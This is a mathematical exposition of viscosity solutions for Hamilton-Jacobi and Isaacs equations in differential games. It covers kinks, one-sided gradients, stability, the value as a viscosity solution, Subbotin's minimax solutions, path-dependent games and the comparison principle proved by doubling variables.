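The terminal condition u(T,x) = g(x) holds in the ordinary sense. Many texts say that u − φ has a local maximum or minimum at the point, which is equivalent because adding a constant to φ does not change its derivatives.

The directions of the inequalities come from a property of smooth solutions. Suppose that u is a classical solution and that a smooth function φ satisfies −φ_t − H(t,x,Dφ) > 0 throughout some region. Then φ cannot touch u from above inside the region, because the two functions would have the same derivatives at the point of contact, but the expression is zero for u and positive for φ. *Lecture notes on viscosity solutions* (Calder, 2018) shows that the definition keeps exactly this property for functions that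 are not differentiable. If a test function φ touched u from above at a point where the expression was positive, the expression would stay positive in a small region around the point, and the property rules out contact there. The supersolution inequality similarly excludes contact from below where the expression is negative.

### The test on true and false kinks

At the valley of min(0, |x| − τ), the function φ = −τ touches from below. It has φ_t = 1 and φ_x = 0, so

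−φ_t + |φ_x| = −1,

and the supersolution inequality fails. No function touches from above at this point, since a smooth graph cannot rest on the tip of a valley while staying above both sides. The supersolution test is therefore the only one that can expose the error.

For the terminal payoff −x², the value is −(|x| + τ)², which has a ridge at x = 0. Smooth test functions φ can touch the value there only from above. The value has time derivative 2τ at the ridge, so φ_t = 2τ, while φ_x can be anything between −2τ and 2τ. Hence −φ_t + |φ_x| = −2τ + |φ_x| ≤ 0, as a subsolution requires. The supersolution condition holds trivially at the ridge because no test function touches from below. Away from the ridge the value is smooth and solves the equation, so it is a viscosity solution.

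The planar game has the equation −u_t + |u_x| − |u_y| = 0 and the value −(|x| + τ)² + (|y| + τ)². On its valley, at a point with y = 0 and x ≠ 0, the time derivative is 2|x| and the slope in x has size 2(|x| + τ). A function touching from below shares both and has a slope q in y between −2τ and 2τ. The left side of the equation becomes

−2|x| + 2(|x| + τ) − |q| = 2τ − |q| ≥ 0,

so the valley passes. The difference from the false solution lies in the term −|u_y|, which comes from the maximiser's greater strength in that direction.

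At the origin, where the ridge and the valley cross, the valley prevents any smooth function from touching the value from above, and the ridge prevents any from touching it from below. The definition therefore imposes no condition there. This cannot happen at every point of a continuous function. If a steep enough upward-opening paraboloid centered over any chosen point is lowered until it meets the graph, it touches the graph from above close to that point. Points with test functions from above are therefore dense, and so are points with test functions from below.

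### Multiplying by −1 changes the solutions

The equations −u_t + |u_x| = 0 and u_t − |u_x| = 0 have the same smooth solutions but different viscosity solutions, because multiplying by −1 reverses the inequalities without swapping the test functions that touch from above with those that touch from below. The second form requires a smooth function φ touching u from above to satisfy φ_t − |φ_x| ≤ 0 at the point of contact. The true value, −(|x| + τ)², fails this test at its ridge, x = 0, where a function with φ_t = 2τ and φ_x = 0 can touch it from above and φ_t − |φ_x| = 2τ > 0.

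The false solution min(0, |x| − τ), by contrast, passes. Every function touching its valley from below has φ_t = 1 and |φ_x| ≤ 1, so φ_t − |φ_x| ≥ 0. Every function touching the ridges along |x| = τ from above gives φ_t − |φ_x| = 0.

The second form belongs to a different problem, in which data at an initial time determine the solution at later times. For the data min(0, |x| − T) at t = 0, the correct solution to that problem is min(0, |x| − τ). The sign of the equation therefore fixes the direction of time, so the minus signs in −V_t − H(t,x,DV) = 0 matter. Calder calls the asymmetry counterintuitive but necessary, and gives an example without time, in which −|x| is a viscosity solution of |u'| − 1 = 0 but not of −|u'| + 1 = 0.

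If we also replace u by −u, the solutions do correspond. Turning the graph upside down swaps the test functions that touch it from above with those that touch it from below, which compensates for the reversed inequalities. In a game, this means the players swap roles and the payoff changes sign.

### One-sided gradients

Crandall, Evans and Lions (1984), in *Some Properties of Viscosity Solutions of Hamilton-Jacobi Equations*, give an equivalent definition that makes kinks easier to check. Write y = (t,x), and let q be a vector with one component for time and one for each state coordinate. The superdifferential D⁺u(y₀) is the set of all q such that

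u(y) ≤ u(y₀) + q·(y − y₀) + o(|y − y₀|),

where the last term stands for an error that shrinks faster than the distance to y₀. The subdifferential D⁻u(y₀) has ≥ instead. A function is differentiable at y₀ if one vector satisfies both inequalities.

Let F(y,q) = −q_t − H(t,x,q_x) be the left side of the Isaacs equation with q in place of the derivatives. Then u is a subsolution if F(y,q) ≤ 0 for every q in D⁺u(y), and a supersolution if F(y,q) ≥ 0 for every q in D⁻u(y).

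This is the same definition, because D⁺u(y₀) consists exactly of the gradients at y₀ of test functions that touch u from above. If φ touches u from above, its first-order expansion gives the inequality for q = Dφ(y₀). Conversely, suppose q is in D⁺u(y₀), and let e(r) be the largest amount by which u exceeds the plane u(y₀) + q·(y − y₀) within distance r of y₀. Then e(r) shrinks faster than r, but it need not be smooth, so we replace it by its average over the radii from r to 2r and then average the result in the same way. Because e never decreases as r grows, neither averaging lowers it, and the second gives a function with a continuous derivative that vanishes at r = 0. Adding this function to the plane gives a test function that touches u from above with gradient q.

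Two facts follow quickly. If u is a classical solution, both sets contain only the gradient Du(y), where F is zero, so u is a viscosity solution. Conversely, let u be a viscosity solution that is differentiable at some point y₀. Then Du(y₀) belongs to both sets, which gives F ≤ 0 and F ≥ 0, and so

F(y₀, Du(y₀)) = 0.

A Lipschitz function is differentiable almost everywhere, by Rademacher's theorem. A Lipschitz viscosity solution therefore satisfies the equation almost everywhere, and the definition adds requirements only at the points where the solution is not differentiable.

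A viscosity solution need not be differentiable anywhere. For example, if neither player can move the state (f = 0) and there is no running cost, then V(t,x) = g(x) and the equation is −V_t = 0. Any test function φ that touches V has φ_t = 0 at the point of contact, because V is constant in time. So V is a viscosity solution even if g is continuous but nowhere differentiable.

For a function made of smooth pieces, the one-sided gradients reduce the test to a short calculation. Suppose that two pieces meet along a smooth surface. They agree on the surface, so their gradients can differ only in the direction perpendicular to it. Crandall and colleagues show that at a ridge, D⁺u is the line segment between the two gradients and D⁻u is empty, while at a valley it is the other way round. The function is a viscosity solution if and only if

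- each piece is a classical solution,
- F ≤ 0 on the whole segment between the gradients at every ridge, and
- F ≥ 0 on the whole segment between the gradients at every valley.

This gives a way to check the solutions built by Isaacs's geometric method wherever two pieces meet along a dispersal or equivocal surface. Each piece solves the equation, so F is zero at both ends of the segment. If the only player is a minimiser, H is concave and F is convex, so F cannot be positive between the ends. Every ridge therefore passes, and a valley passes only if F is zero along the entire segment. If the only player is a maximiser, ridges and valleys swap roles. In a game, F may be convex in one direction and concave in another, so whether a ridge or valley passes depends on the direction in which the gradient jumps.

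### Pasting solutions together

The valley in the false solution comes from choosing the wrong one of two smooth solutions. The functions x − τ and −x − τ are classical solutions of the test game's equation, with terminal payoffs x and −x. At each point, the lower one equals −|x| − τ, which is the value for the payoff −|x|, reached by the same play as for −x². The higher one equals |x| − τ, which has terminal payoff |x| but is negative near x = 0, even though the payoff can never be negative.

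Crandall and colleagues prove that the maximum of two subsolutions u and v is a subsolution, and that the minimum of two supersolutions is a supersolution. If φ touches max(u,v) from above at a point where u ≥ v, then φ also touches u from above there, so it satisfies the subsolution inequality. But the maximum of two supersolutions need not be a supersolution, as |x| − τ shows.

### Uniform limits of solutions are solutions

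Approximations to the value are useful only if their limit solves the right equation, but a limit of functions that satisfy the equation almost everywhere may not satisfy it anywhere. Let sₙ(x) be the distance from x to the nearest multiple of 1/n, a sawtooth with slopes ±1 and height 1/(2n). Then uₙ = sₙ(x) − τ satisfies −u_t + |u_x| = 0 almost everywhere. As n grows, the slopes stay ±1 but the height shrinks to zero, so uₙ converges uniformly to −τ, for which the left side of the equation is −1 at every point.

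Viscosity solutions do not have this defect. Suppose each uₙ is a viscosity solution of the equation with Hamiltonian Hₙ, and uₙ → u and Hₙ → H uniformly on bounded closed sets of their arguments. Then u is a viscosity solution of the equation with Hamiltonian H.

To prove this, let φ touch u from above at y₀. Add |y − y₀|² to φ, which leaves its gradient at y₀ unchanged and makes u strictly smaller than φ at every other nearby point. On the boundary of a small ball around y₀, u − φ is then lower than at the centre by some fixed margin. Once uₙ differs from u by less than half of this margin, the maximum of uₙ − φ over the ball lies at an interior point yₙ. Since the ball can be as small as we like, we can choose these points so that yₙ → y₀. After adding a constant, φ touches uₙ from above at yₙ, and therefore

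−φ_t(yₙ) − Hₙ(yₙ, Dφ(yₙ)) ≤ 0.

Because the derivatives of φ are continuous, letting n → ∞ gives −φ_t(y₀) − H(y₀, Dφ(y₀)) ≤ 0. The argument for test functions from below is the same with the inequalities reversed.

The proof never uses the derivatives of uₙ, which may not exist and need not converge. The sawtooth functions are not a counterexample because each has valleys that fail the supersolution test.

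Stability also explains why all the false solutions of the test game are too low. The game's F(q) = −q_t + |q_x| is convex. If a Lipschitz function satisfies F ≤ 0 almost everywhere, its averages over small balls are smooth and, by convexity, also satisfy F ≤ 0. As the balls shrink, the averages converge uniformly to the original function, so by stability it is a viscosity subsolution. Calder sets a more general version of this as an exercise. By the comparison principle, a subsolution with the right terminal data cannot lie above the value.

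In the planar game F is not convex, and a function that satisfies the equation almost everywhere can be too low or too high, so for games the definition needs both the subsolution and the supersolution inequality. With terminal payoff 0, min(0, |x| − τ) is again a false solution that is too low, and max(0, τ − |y|) is one that is too high. The second function has a ridge at y = 0, where φ = τ touches it from above and gives −φ_t = 1, which violates the subsolution inequality.

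### Where the name and the idea come from

The word "viscosity" refers to an older way of choosing a solution. Add a small multiple of the Laplacian Δu, the sum of the second derivatives in the state, to get

−u_t − H(t,x,Du) − εΔu = 0.

A term of this form models viscosity in the equations of fluid flow, and in a game it corresponds to small random noise. Under suitable assumptions, it makes the solution smooth. One then lets ε tend to 0. In the test game with terminal payoff 0, u = 0 solves the modified equation for every ε, so the limit is also 0, which is the true value.

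If the smooth solutions uᵉ converge uniformly, their limit is a viscosity solution. The proof is almost the same as for stability. Where uᵉ − φ has a maximum, the first derivatives of the two functions agree and Δuᵉ ≤ Δφ, so −φ_t − H(t,x,Dφ) ≤ εΔφ, and the right side tends to 0 as ε → 0. But the definition itself contains no viscosity term, and Calder remarks that "comparison solutions" would have been an equally good name.

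Moving the derivatives onto φ is older than the definition. Evans used this step in *On Solving Certain Nonlinear Partial Differential Equations by Accretive Operator Methods* (1980) to let ε tend to 0 in a Hamilton–Jacobi equation. Fleming and Friedman had already proved convergence with stochastic differential games, and others had direct proofs that required H to be convex in the gradient. Evans wanted a direct proof without convexity. His estimates gave uniform convergence of the functions along a sequence of ε but only weak convergence of their gradients, meaning that local averages of the gradients converge while the gradients themselves may keep oscillating, as in the sawtooth example. Weak convergence is not enough to pass to the limit inside a nonlinear H, so he compared uᵉ with a fixed smooth function φ at a point where their difference is largest, and only the derivatives of φ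 remained in the limit.

Evans applied these inequalities at points where the limit is differentiable, using test functions with the same gradient there, and concluded that the limit solves the equation almost everywhere. He took this as the meaning of "solution" and did not turn the inequalities themselves into a definition. He noted that such solutions need not be unique, and that he knew no direct proof that the whole family uᵉ has a single limit, although Fleming's game-theoretic method gave a proof. The 1980 paper also contains a smoothing construction like the one used above to turn a one-sided gradient into a test function.

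Crandall and Lions defined a solution by these inequalities and required them to hold wherever a test applies. They published a short note on a uniqueness condition for generalised solutions in 1981, and the full theory, with theorems on uniqueness, stability and existence, in 1983. *History, Examples, Motivation and First Definitions*, a later textbook chapter, likewise credits Evans's papers of 1978 and 1980 with the idea for passing to limits, and Crandall and Lions with the uniqueness criterion.

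The original definition used the product ψ(u − k), where k is a constant and ψ is a nonnegative smooth function that vanishes outside a bounded set. It imposed the subsolution inequality at a point where this product has a positive maximum C. Near that point u ≤ k + C/ψ, with equality at the point, so k + C/ψ is a test function that touches u from above. The 1983 paper proved this definition equivalent to the ones with touching functions and one-sided gradients, but did not use them.

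In 1984, Crandall and colleagues took these two forms as their starting point, prompted by Evans's further work on max-min methods for Hamilton–Jacobi equations. Many of their results, including stability and the criterion for kinks, had appeared in 1983, but the new proofs were much shorter. The theory later grew to include equations with second derivatives. *User's Guide to Viscosity Solutions of Second Order Partial Differential Equations*, by Crandall, Ishii and Lions, treats first-order equations, including the Isaacs equation of a differential game, as the extreme case with no second derivatives.

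## Why is the value of the game a viscosity solution?

To derive the Isaacs equation, we put the value into the dynamic programming principle and differentiated it, which is not allowed at a kink. We can turn this derivation into a proof by differentiating a test function instead and then comparing it with the value. Evans and Panagiotis Souganidis published this proof in 1984 for the lower and upper values with nonanticipative strategies, and Bardi gives a version of it. The definition of a viscosity solution requires a continuous function, so we first have to check that the values are continuous.

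### How regular the value is

We assumed that the control sets are compact and that f, L and g are continuous, bounded and Lipschitz in the state, so one constant C bounds their sizes and Lipschitz constants. Every payoff therefore lies between −C(1 + T) and C(1 + T), and so do both values.

If the players use the same pair of controls from two starting states x and x̂, the distance between the trajectories grows at a rate of at most C times itself, so it never exceeds e^(CT)|x − x̂|. The two payoffs therefore differ by at most K|x − x̂|, with K = C(1 + T)e^(CT). A nonanticipative strategy responds to the opponent's control and not to the state, so player a can use the same strategy from both starting states. The bound holds for every strategy α and every control b, so it still holds after we take the supremum over b and then the infimum over α. Hence V⁻ is Lipschitz in x with constant K,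 and so is V⁺.

Over a time interval of length h, the running cost is at most Ch and the state moves by at most Ch, so by the dynamic programming principle V⁻(t,x) and V⁻(t + h,x) differ by at most C(1 + K)h.

These constants are crude. In the test game x' = 2a + b, two trajectories with the same controls stay parallel, so V has the same Lipschitz constant G in x as the terminal payoff. The speed can reach 3, so the general argument gives the bound 3G in time. But the equation gives V_t = |V_x| ≤ G wherever V is differentiable. The general bound is larger because it doesn't account for the players pushing against each other.

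A Lipschitz value can have kinks but no jumps. In *Isaacs' Equations for Value-Functions of Differential Games*, Frankowska and Quincampoix (1992) show that the values are still continuous when g is continuous but not Lipschitz, under assumptions on the dynamics that include convex sets of available velocities.

### Proving the dynamic programming principle

Let R be the right side of the dynamic programming principle for V⁻. Then R is the lower value of a game that ends at time t + h, with terminal payoff V⁻(t + h,·) evaluated at the state reached.

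To prove that V⁻(t,x) ≤ R, suppose player a uses a strategy on [t, t + h] that comes within ε of R. At time t + h he knows the state z and switches to a strategy that comes within ε of V⁻(t + h,z). The combined strategy is nonanticipative and guarantees a payoff of at most R + 2ε for every ε > 0.

For the other direction, let α be any strategy that guarantees at most V⁻(t,x) + ε. Player b has a control b₁ on [t, t + h] that makes the running cost plus V⁻ at the new state z at least R − ε. After time t + h, the rest of α is a strategy for the game starting from z, so some continuation b₂ yields at least V⁻(t + h,z) − ε. Playing b₁ and then b₂ against α therefore yields at least R − 2ε, so R ≤ V⁻(t,x) + 3ε. Since ε is arbitrary, R ≤ V⁻(t,x). This direction requires α to be nonanticipative, because otherwise its replies on [t, t + h] could depend on b₂, and z could change with them.

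### From the principle to the equation

The claim is that V⁻ is a viscosity solution of −V_t − H⁻(t,x,DV) = 0. Let φ be a test function that touches V⁻ at (t₀,x₀), and write

Λ(a,b) = φ_t + L + Dφ·f,

with everything evaluated at (t₀,x₀) and the actions a and b. This is the rate at which φ plus the accumulated cost changes when the players use these actions. By the definition of the lower Hamiltonian,

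max over b of min over a of Λ(a,b) = φ_t + H⁻(t₀,x₀,Dφ).

Suppose that φ touches from above but the subsolution inequality fails. Then this max-min equals −θ for some θ > 0, so for every action b there is an answer a with Λ(a,b) ≤ −θ. Player a needs a measurable rule for choosing these answers. If Λ(a,b) ≤ −θ, then Λ(a,b′) ≤ −3θ/4 for all b′ near b, so the same answer can be used throughout a neighbourhood of b. Since B is compact, finitely many such neighbourhoods cover it, and player a needs only finitely many answers. This gives a measurable rule r, and α[b](s) = r(b(s)) is a nonanticipative strategy.

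Over a short time h the state stays within Ch of x₀, so by continuity φ plus the cost keeps falling at a rate of at least θ/2 along the trajectory. Integrating gives

∫ L ds + φ(t₀ + h, x(t₀ + h)) ≤ φ(t₀,x₀) − θh/2

for every control b. We can now replace φ by V⁻, since the two agree at (t₀,x₀) and V⁻ ≤ φ nearby:

∫ L ds + V⁻(t₀ + h, x(t₀ + h)) ≤ V⁻(t₀,x₀) − θh/2.

Player a would thus have a strategy that beats the value by θh/2 whatever player b does, which contradicts the dynamic programming principle.

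Now suppose that φ touches V⁻ from below and the supersolution inequality fails. The max-min is some θ > 0, so there is an action b* for which Λ(a,b*) ≥ θ for every a. If player b holds b* for a time h, φ plus the cost rises by at least θh/2 against every strategy of player a. Since V⁻ ≥ φ nearby, V⁻ plus the cost rises by at least as much, which again contradicts the principle.

We can apply this second half to the false solution from the previous section, u = min(0, |x| − τ), for the test game with terminal payoff 0. At x = 0, u equals −τ. A time h later, u is at least −τ + h wherever the state has moved. So u increases from x = 0 however the players play, which violates the dynamic programming principle.

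### Why max over b comes first

The definition of V⁻ has the infimum over strategies on the outside, while H⁻ has the maximum over b on the outside. The order appears to change, but a strategy is a whole table of answers and not a single action. At one instant, with the state frozen, the past of b has no bearing on Λ, and all that a strategy can usefully contain is a rule r that assigns an answer to each action. Player a can fill in the best answer for each b separately, so

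inf over r of sup over b of Λ(r(b),b) = max over b of min over a of Λ(a,b).

For example, if Λ = (a − b)² and each action is 0 or 1, the rule r(b) = b achieves 0, but if player a had to choose first, it could not do better than 1. With the roles reversed, the same proof shows that V⁺ is a viscosity solution of −V_t − H⁺(t,x,DV) = 0.

### The same theorem for other definitions of value

Fleming's and Friedman's definitions of value, which use games in discrete time, require different proofs. In Fleming's version of the lower value, the players choose constant actions for a step of length δ. One starts from W(T,x) = g(x) and works backwards:

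W(t,x) = max over b of min over a of { δL + W(t + δ, x + δf) }.

In Friedman's version, each player chooses a whole control for the next interval, one player before the other, and the state follows the original differential equation. In both definitions, the dynamic programming principle holds at the division points by construction, but it is hard to show that the values of the discretized games converge as the steps shrink. With nonanticipative strategies, the lower and upper values exist from the start, but the dynamic programming principle has to be proved.

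The original convergence proofs added random noise to the game and let it vanish. Crandall and Lions could then use the stability of viscosity solutions to conclude that the limits were viscosity solutions. In *Approximation Schemes for Viscosity Solutions of Hamilton-Jacobi Equations* (1983), Souganidis avoided the noise by treating the backward recursions as numerical schemes for the Isaacs equation. He proved that such schemes converge to its viscosity solution, which shows that both Fleming's and Friedman's limits exist and identifies them. Jensen, Barron and Evans gave a different proof for Friedman's definition in *Viscosity solutions of Isaacs' equations and differential games with Lipschitz controls* (1984). Because the equation has only one viscosity solution with given terminal data, all these lower values are equal to each other, and so are all the upper values.

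### Subbotin's minimax solutions

Krasovskii and Subbotin's school had its own definition of value for positional games, in which the players use feedback rules. *On a Structure of the Set of Differential Games Values* (2008) describes three variants. In two of them, one player uses a feedback strategy and the other uses a counter-strategy, which can also depend on the opponent's current action. In the third, under Isaacs' condition, both players use feedback strategies.

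Stability is a central notion in this theory. Roughly, a function W is stable for player a if, whatever action player b holds, player a can move the state so that W plus the accumulated cost does not rise. Given such a function, player a has a feedback rule that guarantees him W. *Approximate solutions of continuous-time stochastic games* (2016) recalls this fact and the later theorem that the stable functions are exactly the supersolutions of the Isaacs equation.

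In 1980, before Crandall and Lions published their definition, Subbotin expressed stability through directional derivatives. These are useful at a kink, where a function can still have a definite rate of change in each direction. For a locally Lipschitz W and a velocity v, let d⁻W(v) and d⁺W(v) be the lower and upper limits of

[W(t + h, x + hv) − W(t,x)] / h

as h falls to 0. By switching quickly between actions, a player can also produce averages of the corresponding velocities and costs. For a fixed b, let F_b be the closed convex hull of the pairs (f, L) that player a can produce, and for a fixed a let F_a be the corresponding set for player b. Subbotin's conditions, in the form with a running cost, are:

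- for every b, some pair (v,ℓ) in F_b has d⁻W(v) + ℓ ≤ 0, and
- for every a, some pair (v,ℓ) in F_a has d⁺W(v) + ℓ ≥ 0.

So player a can always stop W plus the cost from rising, and player b can always stop it from falling. Subbotin proved that these inequalities, together with the terminal condition, characterise the value of a positional game.

The test game with terminal payoff −x² has value −(|x| + τ)², which has a ridge at x = 0. The derivative there in the direction v is 2τ(1 − |v|). Whatever b is, player a can make the speed |2a + b| at least 1, so the first condition holds. Whatever a is, player b can keep the speed at most 1, so the second condition holds too. For the false solution min(0, |x| − τ), the derivative at x = 0 is 1 + |v|, which is positive in every direction, so the first condition fails.

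### Why the two notions agree

Subbotin's conditions come from what players can do, and the viscosity inequalities come from the differential equation. Lions and Souganidis proved that for locally Lipschitz functions they are equivalent. The key step is that viscosity sub- and supersolutions satisfy one half of the dynamic programming principle each. If W is a supersolution of the lower-value equation, then

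W(t,x) ≥ inf over α of sup over b of { ∫ₜᵗ⁺ʰ L ds + W(t + h, x(t + h)) },

and a subsolution satisfies the inequality with ≤.

The proof uses an auxiliary game that stops at time t + h and has the terminal payoff W(t + h,·). The right side of the inequality is the lower value of this game, which we already know is a viscosity solution of the same equation. W is a supersolution with the same terminal data, so by the comparison principle it is greater than or equal to this lower value. Lions and Souganidis multiply by cut-off functions so that the argument also works in a bounded domain. Because the proof relies on comparison, it does not give an independent proof of uniqueness.

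We get the directional inequality by letting h → 0. Let player b hold one action b. Whatever player a does, the average velocity and average cost over [t, t + h] lie in F_b, up to an error that vanishes with h. By the inequality for W, some pair (v_h,ℓ_h) in F_b then makes [W(t + h, x + hv_h) − W(t,x)]/h + ℓ_h at most an error that vanishes with h. Since F_b is compact, these pairs converge to a pair (v,ℓ) in F_b along some sequence h → 0. Because W is Lipschitz, replacing the pairs by their limit changes the expression by an amount that also vanishes, so d⁻W(v) + ℓ ≤ 0. The second condition follows in the same way from the subsolution inequality for the upper-value equation, which is the same equation under Isaacs' condition.

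The converse is easier. If φ touches W from below at (t,x), then φ rises no faster than W in any direction, so φ_t + Dφ·v ≤ d⁻W(v). By Subbotin's first condition, for every b there is therefore a pair (v,ℓ) in F_b with φ_t + Dφ·v + ℓ ≤ 0. This expression is linear in (v,ℓ), so its minimum over the convex hull is attained by a single action a. Hence φ_t + H⁻(t,x,Dφ) ≤ 0, which is the supersolution inequality.

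Subbotin later gave a direct proof that doesn't need the Lipschitz assumption. Gomoyunov and Plaksin (2022) describe its main idea in *Equivalence of minimax and viscosity solutions of path-dependent Hamilton–Jacobi equations*. If a function has positive lower derivatives at a point in every direction of a convex cone, then arbitrarily close to that point there is another where the function has a subgradient whose inner product with every direction in the cone is positive. So if the first condition fails at a point, some subgradient nearby violates the supersolution inequality. Frankowska and Quincampoix obtained a similar equivalence for semicontinuous functions, which can jump. They replaced the ordinary directional derivative with one that also lets the direction vary slightly in the limit. Part of their result needs no regularity of the terminal payoff when the game has a saddle point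 in feedback strategies.

### A definition without derivatives

The name "minimax solution" now usually refers to a version that removes derivatives of W altogether. Let c be a bound on how fast H changes with p. A function W is an upper minimax solution if it is lower semicontinuous and, for every vector p, every (t,x) and every later time s,

inf over y of { W(s,y(s)) − ∫ₜˢ [p·y' − H(r,y,p)] dr } ≤ W(t,x),

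where y ranges over paths that start at x with speed at most c. The expression in square brackets is the rate at which a smooth solution with gradient p would change along the path. A lower minimax solution is upper semicontinuous and satisfies the inequality with sup and ≥. A minimax solution is both.

The paths need not come from the players' actions, and the definition depends on the game only through H. For the false solution at x = 0, the integral vanishes when p = 0 because H(0) = 0. The inequality then requires a path along which W does not rise, and no such path exists.

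Test functions are often more convenient for an analyst. They made the stability proof in the previous section short, and they extend to equations with second derivatives. Minimax solutions relate more directly to the game, since each inequality describes a direction or a path that preserves a guarantee. They also don't require finding a point where a smooth function touches W, which is a serious advantage when the state is not a finite list of numbers.

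### Games that remember the past

Suppose we add delayed feedback to the test game, so that x'(s) = 2a(s) + b(s) − x(s − 1). What can happen next now depends on where the system has been during the last unit of time as well as on its present position, so the value depends on a path x(·). In general, the dynamics and the payoff can depend on the whole history.

The Isaacs equation survives with a suitable notion of derivative. A functional V of time and path has coinvariant derivatives V_t and ∇V at a given history if, for every Lipschitz continuation of the path,

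V(s, x(·)) − V(t, x(·)) = V_t·(s − t) + ∇V·(x(s) − x(t)) + o(s − t).

Only the continuation varies, so ∇V has as many components as the position x(t), even though the history is infinite-dimensional. The equation is again −V_t − H(t,x(·),∇V) = 0.

The usual arguments with test functions are harder to use for path-dependent equations, for two reasons. Closed bounded sets of continuous paths are not compact, so a continuous functional on such a set may have no minimum, and there may be no point where the test function touches the solution. The natural distance between two paths, the largest gap between them, is also not smooth enough for building test functions. The minimax definition partly avoids both problems, and its theory for path-dependent equations was developed before the viscosity theory.

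Gomoyunov and Plaksin proved that the two notions still agree for a natural definition of viscosity solution with coinvariant derivatives. They constructed a smooth functional to measure the size of a path and used the Borwein–Preiss variational principle, which guarantees that a functional attains its minimum after a small perturbation. Their theorem also requires, roughly, that the solution depend continuously on the current position and on the history measured by an integral. *Viscosity and minimax solutions for path-dependent Hamilton-Jacobi equations in infinite dimensions* (2025) proves the equivalence even when the current position is infinite-dimensional, and derives existence, uniqueness and stability of viscosity solutions from it.

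*Minimax solutions of path-dependent Hamilton–Jacobi equations under weakened assumptions* (Gomoyunov, 2026) extends the minimax theory to data that are only measurable in time. Forces can switch on and off abruptly, and the bounds on speed and cost need only be integrable over time instead of constant. For example, a speed limit can grow like 1/√(T − t) near the end because its integral is finite. Gomoyunov averaged the Hamiltonian over short time windows, which makes it continuous, so the existing theory provides minimax solutions. A new stability theorem shows that these solutions converge to a solution of the original equation as the windows shrink. The theorem measures the difference between Hamiltonians by its integral over time instead of its largest value.

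He proved that the lower and upper values of a game with delays, again defined with nonanticipative strategies, are the minimax solutions for H⁻ and H⁺. Under Isaacs' condition the game therefore has a value. He leaves open whether the viscosity approach can reach the same generality.

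## Why is there only one viscosity solution, and what does that prove about the game?

Under Isaacs' condition, the lower and upper values are viscosity solutions of the same equation with the same terminal payoff. If the problem has only one solution, the two values must be equal. Crandall and Lions proved uniqueness when they introduced viscosity solutions. Uniqueness follows from the comparison principle, which also bounds how much the value can change when the game changes slightly.

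### The comparison principle

Let H be continuous and suppose that, for some constant C,

|H(t,x,p) − H(t,y,p)| ≤ C(1 + |p|)|x − y| and |H(t,x,p) − H(t,x,q)| ≤ C|p − q|.

Let u be a subsolution and v a supersolution of −V_t − H(t,x,DV) = 0, both bounded and uniformly continuous for 0 ≤ t ≤ T and all x. If u(T,x) ≤ v(T,x) for every x, then u ≤ v everywhere.

Two solutions with the same terminal payoff are each a subsolution and a supersolution, so each lies below the other and they are equal.

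Both bounds hold under Bardi's assumptions that the control sets are compact and that f and L are bounded and Lipschitz in the state. For fixed actions, L + p·f changes by at most C(1 + |p|)|x − y| when the state moves from x to y, and by at most C|p − q| when p changes to q, because |f| ≤ C. Taking a maximum or minimum over actions preserves these bounds. Instead of the second bound, Souganidis assumes only that H is uniformly continuous on bounded sets of p. Games with unbounded controls, such as linear-quadratic games, need a separate argument.

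### Why we cannot simply subtract

The proof is short if u and v are smooth. Choose a small λ > 0 and replace u by u − λ/t. This lowers the left side of the equation by λ/t², and it also keeps any maximum away from t = 0. If u − λ/t − v has a positive maximum, it occurs at some time 0 < t < T. There Dv = Du and v_t = u_t + λ/t², so

−u_t − H(t,x,Du) ≤ 0 and −u_t − λ/t² − H(t,x,Du) ≥ 0.

Subtracting gives λ/t² ≤ 0, which is impossible.

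At a kink, one of these inequalities may be missing. For example, if u = |x| and v = 2|x|, with no time variable, then u − v is largest at 0. No smooth function can touch u from above there, so the subsolution condition gives no inequality.

The remedy is to evaluate u and v at two different points and charge for the distance between them. In the example, we maximise

|x| − 2|y| − (x − y)²/(2ε).

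The maximum is at y = 0 and x = ±ε. At x = ε, u is smooth with slope 1. This slope also belongs to the subdifferential of v at 0, which is the interval [−2, 2]. We therefore have an inequality for u and one for v with the same slope p, at points ε apart.

Crandall and colleagues proved that if u and v are continuous functions that vanish at infinity, and u > v somewhere, then there are points x and y, as close together as we like, where D⁺u(x) and D⁻v(y) share a vector and u(x) − v(y) is at least the largest value of u − v.

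### The proof by doubling the variables

Suppose that the theorem is false. By continuity, u − v equals some 3σ > 0 at a point (t̄,x̄) with t̄ > 0. Write ⟨x⟩ = √(1 + |x|²) and maximise

Φ = u(t,x) − v(s,y) − |x − y|²/(2ε) − |t − s|²/(2δ) − β⟨x⟩ − λ/t

over both times and both states. The term β⟨x⟩ handles growth at infinity: since u and v are bounded, Φ tends to −∞ as x or y goes to infinity, so it has a maximum. We choose λ and β small enough that β⟨x̄⟩ + λ/t̄ ≤ σ. The maximum of Φ is then at least 2σ, whatever ε and δ are. From now on, (t,x) and (s,y) denote the points where it occurs.

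**The points are close.** If M bounds |u| and |v|, then |x − y|² ≤ 4Mε and |t − s|² ≤ 4Mδ, because otherwise Φ would be negative. We need a slightly better estimate for the states. Moving y to x cannot increase Φ, so

|x − y|²/(2ε) ≤ v(s,x) − v(s,y).

The right side tends to 0 with ε because v is uniformly continuous. Hence |x − y|²/ε → 0.

**The times are interior.** If t = T, then u(T,x) ≤ v(T,x), so Φ ≤ v(T,x) − v(s,y), which is less than 2σ for small ε and δ. The continuity of u rules out s = T in the same way. The term λ/t keeps t, and therefore s, away from 0.

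**The penalties serve as test functions.** Write p = (x − y)/ε and q = (t − s)/δ, and let e be the gradient of ⟨x⟩, which has length less than 1. If we hold (s,y) fixed, the penalties plus a constant touch u from above at (t,x). Their time derivative is q − λ/t² and their gradient is p + βe. If we hold (t,x) fixed, the negative of the quadratic penalties, plus a constant, touches v from below at (s,y), with time derivative q and gradient p. Therefore

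−q + λ/t² − H(t,x,p + βe) ≤ 0 and −q − H(s,y,p) ≥ 0.

Subtracting removes q, about which we know nothing, and leaves

λ/T² ≤ H(t,x,p + βe) − H(s,y,p).

**The right side tends to 0.** We change the arguments of H one at a time:

- Replacing p + βe by p costs at most Cβ.
- Replacing t by s costs an amount that tends to 0 as δ → 0 with ε and β fixed, because x and p then stay in bounded sets, where H is uniformly continuous.
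- Replacing x by y costs at most C(1 + |p|)|x − y| = C|x − y| + C|x − y|²/ε.

Let δ → 0 first, and then let β and ε tend to 0. The right side vanishes but λ/T² does not, which is a contradiction.

The vector p may grow without limit as ε → 0, but |p||x − y| tends to 0, which is enough for the proof under the hypothesis on H. Replacing u or v with a numerical solution in the same doubling argument gives error estimates for the approximation.

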